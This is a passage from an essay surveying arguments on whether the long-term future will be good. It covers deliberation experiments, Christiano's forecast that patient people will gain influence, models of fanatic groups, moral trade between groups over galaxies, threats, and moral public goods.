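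In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) looked at the reasons behind those rankings. Participants had written and rated about 15,000 criteria for good answers, and the criteria often conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the answer should leave out religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another was that it should include Islamic context. The researchers also made a shorter list for each question, usually of four compatible criteria, which they say often reflects participants' dominant views.

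Combined preferences can look much more orderly than individual ones. In a follow-up study with new answers, scores based on the criteria predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60 per cent of the time, but matched the order produced by averaging everyone's rankings about 75 per cent of the time.

People agree on some things before they deliberate. In a survey of 51,993 Americans published by Anthropic (2026), 67 per cent of Democrats and 62 per cent of Republicans were worried that AI would take jobs, and the most popular hope was that AI would cure diseases. Like other agreement about health and wealth, this is weak evidence of convergence.

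The newest trial, published in November 2026, is the second half of the study by Anthis and colleagues and involved 746 real people from the United States. Each participant worked on budgets for AI safety in three ways: joining a discussion with four AI agents that played other people, sending an agent to speak for them in such a discussion, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. They thought sending an agent was about as fair as taking part themselves.

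Participants also changed their own preferred budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after joining the discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent. These averages don't show whether participants moved closer together. If one person wants to spend 40 per cent on privacy and another wants 60, and both move by 15 points, the gap between them could shrink from 20 points to 10 (at 55 and 45) or grow to 50 (at 25 and 75).

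A high fairness rating also does not show that everyone had equal influence. In nearly 6,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less got budgets closer to what their simulated clients wanted. Most of the real participants worried that someone might manipulate such a system.

### From a weekend to a thousand years

The longest of these exercises took a long weekend, but idealised reflection might take a thousand years or more, so early progress could be a poor guide to the rest. Suppose two groups start 60 points apart on some question, 40 because of factual mistakes and 20 because their values differ. A weekend with good information might reduce the gap to 20 by correcting the mistakes. Further reflection could then close the gap, leave it unchanged or, as Forethought's comparison with two walkers suggests, make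 it much wider, and the weekend's results would not show which to expect.

It is also easier to inform people about present policy. Someone can change their mind about visas after learning how immigration affects wages, but Maya couldn't learn from such evidence whether a billion people with barely good lives are better than a million with wonderful ones. Nobody has relevant experience of that question either, whereas some participants did have relevant experience of abortion. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their method may do poorly in situations where no human has yet become wise.

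Researchers could test this more directly by giving people the same arguments about Maya's worlds in different orders, letting them discuss the arguments for months, and measuring how much they differed in what they valued for its own sake, both then and years later. If the order still made a large difference, anyone who expected reflection to lead to a single answer would have to explain why more time would remove that difference. Convergence would be encouraging, but the participants would all have grown up on the same planet with human brains, and a thousand years of reflection might change both.

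## Christiano's forecast: patient people and a mixture of human interests

Voting rules, bargains and citizens' assemblies all need someone to set them up, but Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, forecast that ordinary history could produce something similar without a plan. He expected people who care about the far future to gain influence over the centuries, and he thought that what they want is close to what most people call moral. He also thought that deliberate efforts to do good create most of the value in the world, even if the people making them have few resources. He therefore expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

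### Why patience might win

Competition need not reward selfishness, although many people believe it does and expect ruthless people and companies to eventually displace everyone else. Suppose Rosa wants to fill the universe with happy people, and Max wants to fill it with copies of himself. If Rosa spends everything she has on making people happy today, Max's descendants will take over. But if she plans ahead, she will gather resources just as Max does and spend them later, so competition will give his values no advantage over hers.

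Christiano gives two reasons why history hasn't looked like this. Animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution could make them spread only by giving them drives that happen to have that effect. People can plan this way but can't reliably pass on their values. Their children form their own, and a foundation that wants to grow has to hire staff, whose opinions gradually shift its values back towards those of the general population. Machines that kept their goals and copied them exactly would remove both obstacles. Competition would then favour whoever cared most about the distant future, which Christiano calls "one of the most solid features of an uncertain future".

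Investment is the simplest case. Suppose all wealth earns 5 per cent a year. Impatient people spend 3 points of that and patient people spend 1, so their fortunes grow by 2 and 4 per cent. If the patient start with 1 per cent of all wealth, their share after t years is

share = 1.04ᵗ / (1.04ᵗ + 99 × 1.02ᵗ)

The patient's share of wealth comes to 6.6 per cent after 100 years, about a third after 200, and over 99 per cent after 500. By then the impatient are about 20,000 times as rich as when they started, but they own almost nothing compared with the patient. The result depends mainly on the gap in spending, so it would be similar if the return were only 1 per cent.

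It is much more sensitive to inheritance. Over 25 years, the patient fortune grows about 1.62 times as much as the impatient one. Suppose that every 25 years, 40 per cent of the patient fortune goes to heirs who are impatient, and that no impatient family becomes patient. The patient share then never grows, because 0.6 × 1.62 is less than 1. This may help explain why patient families don't already own nearly all the world's wealth.

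So a lot depends on machines that can preserve values, and on whose values they preserve. A reader of the essay pointed out that people would have to build such machines before human values changed much, give them altruistic goals, and make them efficient enough to survive competition from less far-sighted rivals. Christiano agreed that he hadn't addressed how values might change during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle it above 50 per cent but below 90.

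This is a serious gap in a comparison with arbitrary-goal agents, because a paperclip maximiser is as patient as anyone. Christiano himself says selection would not favour one far-sighted system over another because of its values. If so, selection would preserve a goal of making paperclips as readily as a goal of making people happy, and it would benefit human values only if far-sighted agents held them from the start.

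### What patient people want

If short-term wishes lose their influence, the future depends on what people want for the long run. Christiano thinks these long-term wishes resemble the moral views people state in public. People tend to think about the far future in ways others would praise, even when nobody will hold them to it. Most also endorse whatever they would want on reflection and disapprove of permanently locking in values chosen in haste. Few would want a large fraction of civilisation's resources for themselves. Even someone who cares only about her own nation wants its people to flourish, which by a total utilitarian's standard is not very different from wanting people in general to flourish.

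Christiano admits that he is not well placed to judge this, and that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals. People can also express generous views about the distant future without giving anything up. Someone who now says that the galaxies should benefit everyone might change her mind if she controlled one herself.

Christiano estimated that, if bargaining succeeds, a mixture of humanity's long-term interests would be perhaps a tenth as good as a future that followed his own values, and probably more than a thousandth as good. By those values, a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. His estimate is within the range that Greenblatt later guessed for control by other humans. On a view that puts a low upper limit on how good a future can be, the same mixture could be nearly as good as the ideal.

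Christiano gives no calculation, but a simple one shows what the estimate requires. Suppose a bargain divides the galaxies according to influence. A share s goes to people who would use them exactly as he would, and everyone else's use of a galaxy is worth a fraction q as much to him. Then

value = 100 × (s + (1 − s) × q)

If a tenth of the influence belongs to people like him and he sees no value in what the rest do, the future scores 10. It also scores about 10 if only one person in a thousand is like him but other people's projects are worth a tenth as much to him as his own. The score falls by a factor of 1,000, to 0.1, only if both people like him are very rare and everyone else's projects are almost worthless to him.

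The estimate is less secure if some people's projects do harm. If 1 per cent of the galaxies contained something ten times as bad as his ideal is good, that would cancel all 10 points. Christiano's standard is also unusually generous. He gives most weight to those of his values that depend least on the accidents of his own life, and he feels some obligation to support his peers' values. Someone without these attitudes could agree with all his predictions and still give the mixture a lower score.

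### One per cent of the resources

Selfish people have little reason to create as many happy people as they could, or to make sure that newcomers are beings who enjoy their lives. They might fill the universe with automation that feels nothing, or with minds that crave survival but never feel joy. Self-interest wouldn't lead such minds to make themselves happier. Christiano therefore thinks altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1 per cent of the resources.

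That is true only if a resource produces more than 99 times as much value when someone uses it deliberately to do good. This is plausible on a linear view, for the reason Greenblatt gives about computing power. But the total value may still be very small. If altruists have 1 per cent of the galaxies and everyone else produces less value than they do, the future scores between 1 and 2. The future is good by this standard only if altruists end up with a large share, so the forecast depends on patience after all.

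But patience may not favour altruists. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, replied to the essay a few months later in *The Future of Darwinism* (2013). He accepts that far-sighted altruists could survive competition, but points out that companies, governments and rich people also plan strategically. He doubts that caring about events a million years away helps anyone to displace them. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years also has selfish reasons to be patient. Tomasik guesses that the balance between egoists and altruists will look something like the balance among powerful people today. Compassion for the powerless might not persist, though kindness between agents who can return favours probably would, because it benefits them.

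Tomasik and Christiano could both be right, since a minority of altruists could still produce most of the value. If they held 5 per cent of the galaxies, the future would score a little over 5.

### If value is fragile between people too

Carlsmith raises a different problem about what other people's projects are worth. People's values also differ from one another, so he asks why, if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky claims, slightly wrong values should be ruinous only in machines.

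Moral views agree about familiar cases because people developed them to fit those cases, but they can disagree about others. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral views to train lines that share a track through the city and end in opposite suburbs. Everyone thinks it is good to give to charity, but in Alexander's caricature, a utilitarian with unlimited power would cover the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer would have everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

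People who think alike can still diverge in this way. Classical and negative utilitarians have similar habits of thought and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would seek as much bliss as possible, while negative utilitarians would seek nothingness. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about the exact definition of pleasure, and each side might consider the other's perfect universe nearly worthless. Taken to the extreme, the argument implies that people should not trust even their own future selves, because reading a book or falling in love might change their values.

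Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks anyone who calls small differences fatal in an AI has to explain why they are harmless in another person. If there is no explanation, q is close to 0 and Christiano's mixture is worth only what people exactly like him control. A mathematical analysis from Dovetail Research, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?*, shows that an agent can value everything people value and still cause a disaster by trading those things off at different rates, though it doesn't show how likely such agents are.

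One possible explanation is that real differences between people are not the kind that ruin everything. Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's comparison with faces. A face without a nose looks terrible, but programs that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose. Perhaps people who grow up with human brains and human company likewise don't leave consciousness or friendship out of what they value. This is reasonable for goods that nearly everyone knows from experience, but less reassuring about hymns in stone cubes, which come from a worked-out doctrine.

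People's values might also converge when they reflect. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence. Or selfish and local wishes, like group A's, might take few resources to satisfy, which would leave most galaxies to people with impartial aims. That would deal with egoism, but two impartial aims can conflict as badly as group B's and group C's. Carlsmith also notes that if satiable wishes make people safe, they might make an AI safe too.

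The balance of power is a better answer. The fragility argument imagines one agent remaking the whole universe, whereas people can live together partly because their neighbours never get that much power. One reader of Carlsmith's essay observed that if every agent with different values made things worse, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. Yet it seems no better to share the Earth with 800 million people than with 8 billion. The additional people have different values from ours, but none of them can take everything, and they have much to offer us.

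In the formula, dividing power protects s even when q is 0, without a lottery's risk of getting nothing. But dividing power helps only those who have some to begin with. Carlsmith points out that a balance of power between makers of staples and makers of thumbtacks would not help anyone else.

### Patient fanatics

Fanatics often care intensely about the distant future. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses Nazis, Maoists and religious fundamentalists as examples, and models how such groups might spread. Each group's share xᵢ of the population changes according to how its rate of spread fᵢ compares with the average rate f̄:

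dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

With only two groups, altruists who plan for the long term always win if they spread faster than short-sighted people, however few they are at first. Crawford then adds fanatics, who start at 0.2 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists start at 1 per cent with a rate of 1.5, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20 per cent and then falls, by which time the fanatics make up about half the population and are still growing.

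The same thing can happen to investors. Suppose a sect starts with 0.2 per cent of all wealth and spends almost nothing, so its fortune grows by 5 per cent a year. The table compares the patient altruists' share of wealth with and without the sect.

| Years | Altruists, no sect | Altruists, with sect | Sect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 6.6% | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| 200 | 33% | 23% | 31% |
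| 300 | 77% | 21% | 73% |
| 500 | 99% | 4% | 96% |

How bad this is depends on what the sect wants. Nationalists who fill the galaxies with happy compatriots might satisfy a total utilitarian almost completely. But if the sect wants to punish sinners for ever, the result would be worse than a universe filled with paperclips.

Crawford also considers a version of the model in which several fanatical groups take turns to grow quickly and then shrink, while the altruists grow steadily and overtake them all. This has some historical support, since the Nazis held power for only twelve years. But a short burst of growth could be enough for fanatics to control the future if it came just when someone could lock it in. Either side may also have more influence than its numbers suggest, altruists because they reason carefully and cooperate, and fanatics because they are willing to seize power and silence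 opponents.

People who don't care about the distant future can also shape it. Crawford gives the example of Donald Trump, whom he considers probably short-termist and whose decision to leave the Paris climate agreement could have had long-lasting effects. Careful altruists hesitate because they know that drastic action might cause a catastrophe and that they might reject their present values on reflection. So patience, an advantage when wealth compounds over centuries, can be a handicap when the first irreversible action determines the outcome.

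Altruists who controlled the most powerful AI might also fail to give it their values, or might give it values they would later regret. Fanatics can fail too, but Crawford thinks their failures would help the future less than altruists' failures would harm it, because there are many more ways for the future to go badly than to go well. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to say precisely how likely a good future is.

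His model justifies doubt about whether altruists will win, since small changes to the assumed rates reverse the result. Much of this doubt need not undermine Christiano's forecast, which only requires altruists to keep a reasonable share. Even with the sect, altruists have 4 per cent of the wealth after 500 years. On a linear view, that would be worth 4 points if the sect let them use it and did no harm with the rest.

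### A future that nobody chooses

Fanatics and altruists have a future in mind, but competition could instead produce a world that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an evolutionary future. His definition excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied, so the bargain Christiano hopes for would count as a choice.

Farming may be a historical example. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their numbers grew and they won most fights over territory. But early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, although most people would probably have refused if given the choice.

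Digital minds could go through a similar change much faster, because employers could copy the most productive ones and edit the rest. They might come to love work or live in fear of doing it badly. If consciousness didn't help with the work, it might even disappear. Modern people have more freedom than this because economies have grown faster than populations. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi describes the economist Robin Hanson's view that the present is a brief "dreamtime", which will end when growth slows and population catches up.

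Assadi also expects the inhabitants of such a future to think it perfectly reasonable, whatever it is like. This is a difficulty for anyone who judges futures by idealised preferences, because workers whom competition has shaped to love their work might approve of their world however long they reflected, while people alive today might be horrified after the same amount of reflection. Assadi judges a future by whether people chose it beforehand, and leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be good.

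He describes three conditions under which humanity could choose:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants.
- Independent powers could reach the same result by agreement. Fishers in Alanya, in Turkey, avoided overfishing by drawing lots for places and moving along one place each day, with no outside authority to enforce the system.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that people could safely ignore their competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had the ships to reach them.

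If competition always wins when all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no government) × P(no agreement, given no government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gives each condition an even chance must accept at least a 12.5 per cent probability. To get below 1 per cent, she would have to be about 79 per cent sure of each condition, even after learning that the earlier ones had failed. Few people have grounds for such confidence, especially since whatever prevented a world government might also prevent an agreement. Assadi sets aside the chance that humans go extinct or lose control to AIs first, which would lower the probability. He also warns that a world government could become a tyranny with no outside rival to bring it down.

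Assadi links Christiano's argument to the third condition. Altruists could compete as hard as everyone else until they were safe, and only then start creating the lives they care about. In space, they might lose very little by waiting. A probe that carries instructions for eventually building a good society needs hardly any more storage than one that only makes more probes. If the instructions slowed it by one part in a billion, it would be five light-years behind after a journey of five billion light-years.

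But if defence never becomes easier than attack, the altruists can never safely stop competing. The patient investors have the same problem. They gained on everyone else by spending 1 point a year while others spent 3, so if they begin to spend 4 points on good works, their share will start to shrink. If Rosa can never safely spend what she has gathered, her universe will contain no more happy people than Max's.

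## Partial agreement and trade: Moorhouse and MacAskill

Rosa and Max could make a deal instead of waiting to see who outgrows the other. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how good the future could be if only some people came to care about the right things and then bargained with everyone else. They think a very good future is more likely to come from such bargaining than from general agreement, but that threats could ruin it.

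The "right things" are whatever the correct moral view favours or, for an anti-realist, whatever she would favour on reflection. A future is "mostly great" if it achieves at least half of what is possible, or 50 on the 100-point scale.

### A small target

On a linear view, a mostly great future has to use most of the reachable galaxies for something close to the best possible thing. How close depends on how fast value falls below the best. Suppose Ann ranks every kind of experience that could fill the universe. On a steep list, the best scores 100, the second 50, the third 33 and the twentieth 5, so only the top two would make the future mostly great. On a gentle list, the best also scores 100 but each place scores one point less than the one above, so any of the top 51 would make the future mostly great.

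Forethought expects the lists to be steep. In one survey it cites, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence, because intensity isn't the same as value and nobody knows what other kinds of mind could feel. But being unsure which list is right doesn't make the target much bigger. If Ann thinks the two lists are equally likely, only the top ten experiences each average 50 or more across them.

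A civilisation could also miss the target without noticing. The main theories of wellbeing have similar practical implications today, but the implications would be very different for someone who could design minds. If only experience matters, a universe of machines in constant bliss would be close to perfect, while one of rich human lives would waste most of its resources. If friendship and knowledge matter too, the universe of machines would be nearly worthless.

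A low ceiling on value makes the target larger, but mainly on views that subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views hard to believe. On one of them, a million galaxies of misery and enough galaxies of happiness to balance them would be no better than extinction, yet adding one pleasant solar system would make the whole future mostly great. Some people may still have easily satisfied values, such as wanting their friends and family to live well and the rest of the future not to be appalling. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that anyone reading their essay probably isn't like this, which may be true but isn't an argument against the view.

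### If there are moral truths

Even if few possible futures are very good, people could reach one by aiming for it. General agreement would be enough only if most people with power reached the right view and wanted to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true.

If there are moral truths, careful thinkers may all discover the same ones. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect those truths to strike most people as weird, or even alien. Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people might prefer not to learn the truth, just as they avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Others hold that a person can believe an act is wrong without having any motive to avoid it, so people could accept the truth and carry on as before. For example, you would probably still buy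 your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after countless years of ethical reflection, you would spend the money on something else.

This example is less persuasive about galaxies than about presents, because your partner would be hurt to get nothing, but nobody expects you to give them a distant galaxy. Once people have all they want for themselves, even a weak wish to do good might determine what happens to the rest.

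Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that wealth will probably increase the share of resources that people spend on others, but they point out that some selfish wishes have no limit. Someone might want ever more copies of himself, or more galaxy-sized works of art than his rival has. They estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at 5 per cent, and that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of those earnings. This low share is only limited evidence of selfishness, because billionaires reinvest most of what they earn. Forethought roughly estimates that giving makes up 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend.

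The expectation that moral truths would be weird is also only a guess, and weird ideas can become ordinary. Americans in 1800 would have found today's marriage laws bizarre, but most Americans now live by them without effort. So this half of the argument gives a good reason not to count on people acting on moral truths, but little reason to be confident that they won't.

### If there are none

If anti-realism is true, people could still reach the same values by reflecting in the same way. But an anti-realist has no reason to reflect in a way she doesn't favour, and different people favour different ways. They may differ in how much they trust their first intuitions, how much they value simplicity in a theory, and how far they are willing to move from their present values.

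As Carlsmith noted, even people who value only pleasure might define it differently. Two hedonists would also have to agree on which sizes and types of brain should feel it, and which experiences are best, including experiences no human has ever had. If value falls steeply down Ann's list and Ben's favourite experience is twentieth on it, his perfect universe scores 5 by her standard.

It scores 81 on the gentle list. The argument therefore depends on steep lists as well as disagreement, and there is little evidence that people's lists are steep.

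Anti-realists could reply that the experiences that most attract the minds that have them are a natural point of agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that people often value experiences that don't attract them, such as being pushed out of their comfort zone, and that some people love sad films or hard exercise that others would pay to avoid. This is a good answer for people in general, but it is weaker for hedonists, who might well settle on attraction as their measure of pleasure.

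Several commenters on the essay expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what they want, especially people similar to them now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a six-year-old who is sure that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. After enough reflection, two people who are similar now may have little in common with each other or with their present selves. This is a problem for anyone who cares about others because they are similar, but not for someone who wants people to get what they want whatever they turn into.

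### Agreement and progress so far

An obvious objection is that people already agree about a great deal, and agree about more than they used to. Most societies have turned against slavery, and even dictatorships now claim to be democracies. If this has happened in a few centuries, a few thousand years of better thinking might lead people to agree about the rest.

Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that some agreement comes from pressure. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until 1890, when its president, after years of pressure from the US government, said he had received a revelation to end the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Britain similarly pressed many countries to abolish slavery. Views that people adopted to avoid conflict might diverge again once each group had its own galaxy and nothing to fear from its neighbours.

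People can also easily mistake change for progress, because those with modern values will naturally find that history has led towards the right ones. By other standards, history has partly gone backwards. Factory farms did not exist in 1900 and now kill over 70 billion land animals a year. A total utilitarian might also regret that American families became smaller. If women had continued to have four children each, the country would have over a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Values are not clearly converging now, either. A 2024 study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that Western countries and much of the rest of the world had moved further apart over forty years on questions such as divorce and euthanasia, although Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not vetted the study.

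Perhaps Moorhouse and MacAskill's best point is that the progress still to be made may lack the main force behind past progress, which was pressure from the people who stood to benefit. Enslaved people, women and workers argued, marched and went on strike. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do this, and designers could build digital minds that never complain about their treatment.

These replies show that we can't infer complete agreement from past progress. But the marchers also had to persuade people who stood to lose from change, and they often succeeded. That is some evidence that moral arguments can persuade people against their own interests, which partial agreement requires.

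### All minds or none

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the common expectation that humans will converge with one another but not with AIs or aliens is less plausible than it looks. Anyone who trusts humanity's idealised preferences much more than an arbitrary-goal agent probably assumes something like this. If the target is tiny, a shared human nature is too vague to lead everyone to it. Convergence would need something else, such as better arguments for the correct view or experiences whose goodness is obvious to whoever has them, and that would attract other minds too. So they expect either many kinds of mind to converge or hardly any.

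But a paperclip maximiser could understand every moral argument and still not care, so convergence among minds open to moral argument wouldn't necessarily include it. The reasoning also depends on the steep list. On a gentle list, humans could end up twenty places apart and an AI hundreds of places away, which is the pattern most people expect.

Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that most people would achieve little by seizing as much power as possible, which someone might conclude she should do if hardly any minds converge. If the future is on track to be a hundred-millionth as good as it would be under her sole control, multiplying her power by a hundred would raise it to a millionth. If many minds converge and the future is already on track to score 10, ordinary good work could plausibly add more than that.

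### Deals over galaxies

Moral trade needs much less agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider cases in which as few as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today, comes to hold the right view and wants to act on it. Such a small group could acquire galaxies through trade, much as a millionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth. The present owners will sell because they care less about the coins than he does.

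In their main example, most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy. Like group A, the majority gets nearly everything it wants from a small share, and the utilitarians lose only one galaxy in 20 billion.

Groups could also trade because they value different places, want things at different times, or differ in their attitude to risk. One group might give up a safe galaxy nearby for a claim to a distant one that aliens may already occupy. Superintelligent negotiators could find such deals easily, and might be able to write contracts that nobody could break.

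For two groups with linear views, like B and C, the best hope is still a use of the galaxies that satisfies both, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. For example, if one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they could fill the universe with beings who are both blissful and wise. If each group owns half the galaxies and uses them alone, each scores 50. If the hybrid is 90 per cent as good as the ideal by both standards, each scores 90. If it is only 40 per cent as good, each scores 40 and would do better using its own half alone.

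On steep lists, a successful hybrid is rare. An experience ranked third on someone's list scores 33, which is worse for her than getting half the galaxies for her favourite. A hybrid leaves neither side worse off than a split only if it ranks in the top two on both lists. Similar values don't necessarily help. Two people who both want a universe of worship, but of different gods, may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

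A group with linear preferences therefore gets roughly the share of galaxies it starts with. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population, since few others now care about things on a cosmic scale. If one person in a hundred is an altruist, and people with linear preferences divide nearly all the galaxies equally, altruists would get a tenth of them. The future would then score about 10 by the altruists' standard if they saw no value in everyone else's projects, and less if they also disagreed with one another. Great wealth could reduce the altruists' share by leaving more people with nothing to want except more galaxies.

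A bargain may also be easier to reach early. People who still lack ordinary comforts might settle for those and leave the galaxies to others, but once they are rich, their remaining wishes may be unlimited. People who haven't yet reflected also don't know what they will end up wanting, so they may find it easier to agree on a fair procedure. A majority could undermine trade by banning what it doesn't value, as most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs that a minority prizes. Concentrated power makes trade less useful, because the right view may have no supporters among the few who bargain.

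### Threats

Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat vast numbers of them unless he gives her some of his galaxies. If he gives in, he loses the galaxies. If he refuses and she executes the threat, the animals are mistreated. Either way, the world is worse by Bob's standard than if Alice had never existed, which is not true of an ordinary trade.

A few executed threats can outweigh an otherwise perfect future. If 2 per cent of resources go to executed threats and the other 98 per cent to the best possible use, the score is

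98 − 2 × w

where w is how heavily a resource spent on harm counts compared with one spent on good. If they count equally, the future scores 96. With MacAskill's own multiplier for suffering, around 4 to 10, it scores between 90 and 78. If w is 100, it scores −102. In units where the best future is worth 1, that is 0.98 minus 2. Forethought makes the same point with 1 per cent of resources, which is just enough to push the total below zero when harm counts a hundredfold.

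The weight can be high even for someone who isn't especially concerned about suffering, because making something terrible might take fewer resources than making something equally good. People with good values could also lose heavily even if nobody executes a threat, because they may be less willing than others to make threats, and so hand over galaxies without extorting any in return.

A law against threats is the natural remedy, but it would be hard to write. Existing laws punish blackmail and threats of violence, but they wouldn't stop Alice from telling Bob that she will open a legal factory farm unless he pays her. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would agree to a stricter rule or keep to it. They say they haven't looked into threats closely, and that researchers publish little about them because reading about threats can make people more likely to use them. Their conclusions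 about threats are therefore tentative, though much of their forecast depends on those conclusions.

The table shows whether they expect trade to produce a mostly great future on different moral views.

| Moral view | Some executed threats | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, bad subtracted from good first, bad not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Ceiling, bad subtracted from good first, bad weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
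| Ceiling, good and bad limited separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, bad not weighted heavily | Uncertain, probably not | Probably not |
| Linear, bad weighted heavily | Unlikely | Probably not |

The third row looks too optimistic about a world without threats. *No Easy Eutopia* calculates that, on that view, one star system's worth of bad things among 10²² stars is enough to keep the future's value below 50. Cruelty, neglect or a mistake about which machines can suffer could easily cause that much harm. People who care about such harms could pay others to stop causing them, but they would first have to find every case.

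### Five to ten per cent

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Some of the arguments about trade raised that estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and closer analysis then lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent.

This is his judgement, not a calculation from a model, and it may not describe a typical future. A 10 per cent chance of a future worth 70 and a 90 per cent chance of one worth 1 also average about 8. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent and surviving futures score 10, MacAskill calculates that making survival certain would add 2 points to the expected value, whereas making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72. He doesn't claim that the second task is as easy as the first.

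A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why anyone should aim at such a small target if people will probably miss it. He preferred to think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters, whose crew should improve the ship and head for somewhere reliably good. Improving the ship is close to MacAskill's own priority, which is to reach what he calls viatopia, a state in which the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish and few options are closed. The two would disagree if society reached a safe and pleasant state, because on a linear view, staying there could mean giving up nearly all the value the future could have.

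Another reader expected future people to be so different from us that their world would be neutral on average by our standards. Moorhouse replied that more hopeful positions are "not totally doomed". For example, someone might trust the processes that guide the future to find whatever is valuable, or want only her own part of the universe to go well and nothing repugnant to happen elsewhere. He also distinguished people who want the future to remain recognisably human from people who think a great future must be radically different. He thought the two groups might be able to compromise.

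### What everyone wants a little

In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Tom Davidson, Mia Taylor and MacAskill describe how people with linear preferences could gain far more from trade if they also share a weak desire for the same thing. Even a perfect hybrid, they point out, can only double what each of two traders gets, and a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal by a hundred different standards.

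In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a million people own a galaxy each. Everyone values a galaxy full of simulations of herself at 1,000, a galaxy full of flourishing civilisations at 1, and a galaxy full of other people's simulations at almost nothing. Each person gets 1,000 if they all fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves, but a million if they all agree to create civilisations. The agreement makes everyone a thousand times better off by her own standard, without anyone becoming less selfish.

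Christiano (2020) had used this reasoning in *Moral public goods*, with the example of nobles and peasants. Each noble cares too little about the peasants to give them much, but might vote for a tax on all nobles, because the peasants would then receive far more than she paid.

The 2026 essay also works through a case with $100 trillion and three things to spend it on. A person who spends x dollars on basic comforts and y on simulations of herself, in a world that spends g on the shared good, has satisfaction

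u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

| Who decides | Basic comforts | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When people act together, each dollar one person gives up raises $10 billion for the shared good. That is worth 0.05 to her, twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations. Her satisfaction rises from 260 to 505. The agreement needs at least 5 billion people, because with fewer, she would get more from spending the dollar on simulations.

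However, she would do better still, with a satisfaction of about 755, if everyone else paid and she didn't. One stubborn person can block a contract that takes effect only if everybody signs. If only 90 per cent need to sign, each person is tempted to hope that others will. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore favour taxation by a government in which many people share power, although they would like to find a voluntary method.

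Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider evidential cooperation in large worlds, which could fund shared goods without a government. Someone who believes that the universe contains many agents who reason as she does could treat her own choice as evidence about theirs. Whether she funds the shared good or keeps her money, she should expect that they probably do the same. This removes the temptation to let others pay, but only for people who accept this reasoning.

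The result depends on people's preferences. Today, people who learn that a charity is extremely effective rarely give it a larger share of their income. If future people also devote a fixed share of their resources to shared goods, acting together won't increase that share. Smaller groups may also prefer their own projects. A nationalist who values her nation's good a hundred times as much as the world's would rather join a billion compatriots than 10 billion people, since 100 × 1 is more than 1 × 10. People could also share a bad wish, such as to punish wrongdoers excessively.

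Still, this example supports guiding the future by people's combined wishes better than any hybrid good does. Yudkowsky's machine acts where people's wishes agree, so it could in principle fund the shared good without taxes or contracts. But his rules give more weight to strong wishes than to weak ones, and the wishes in this example are extremely weak. If the machine didn't act on them, each person would get a galaxy of simulations, but only a thousandth of what she could have had.

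### A universe with more in it

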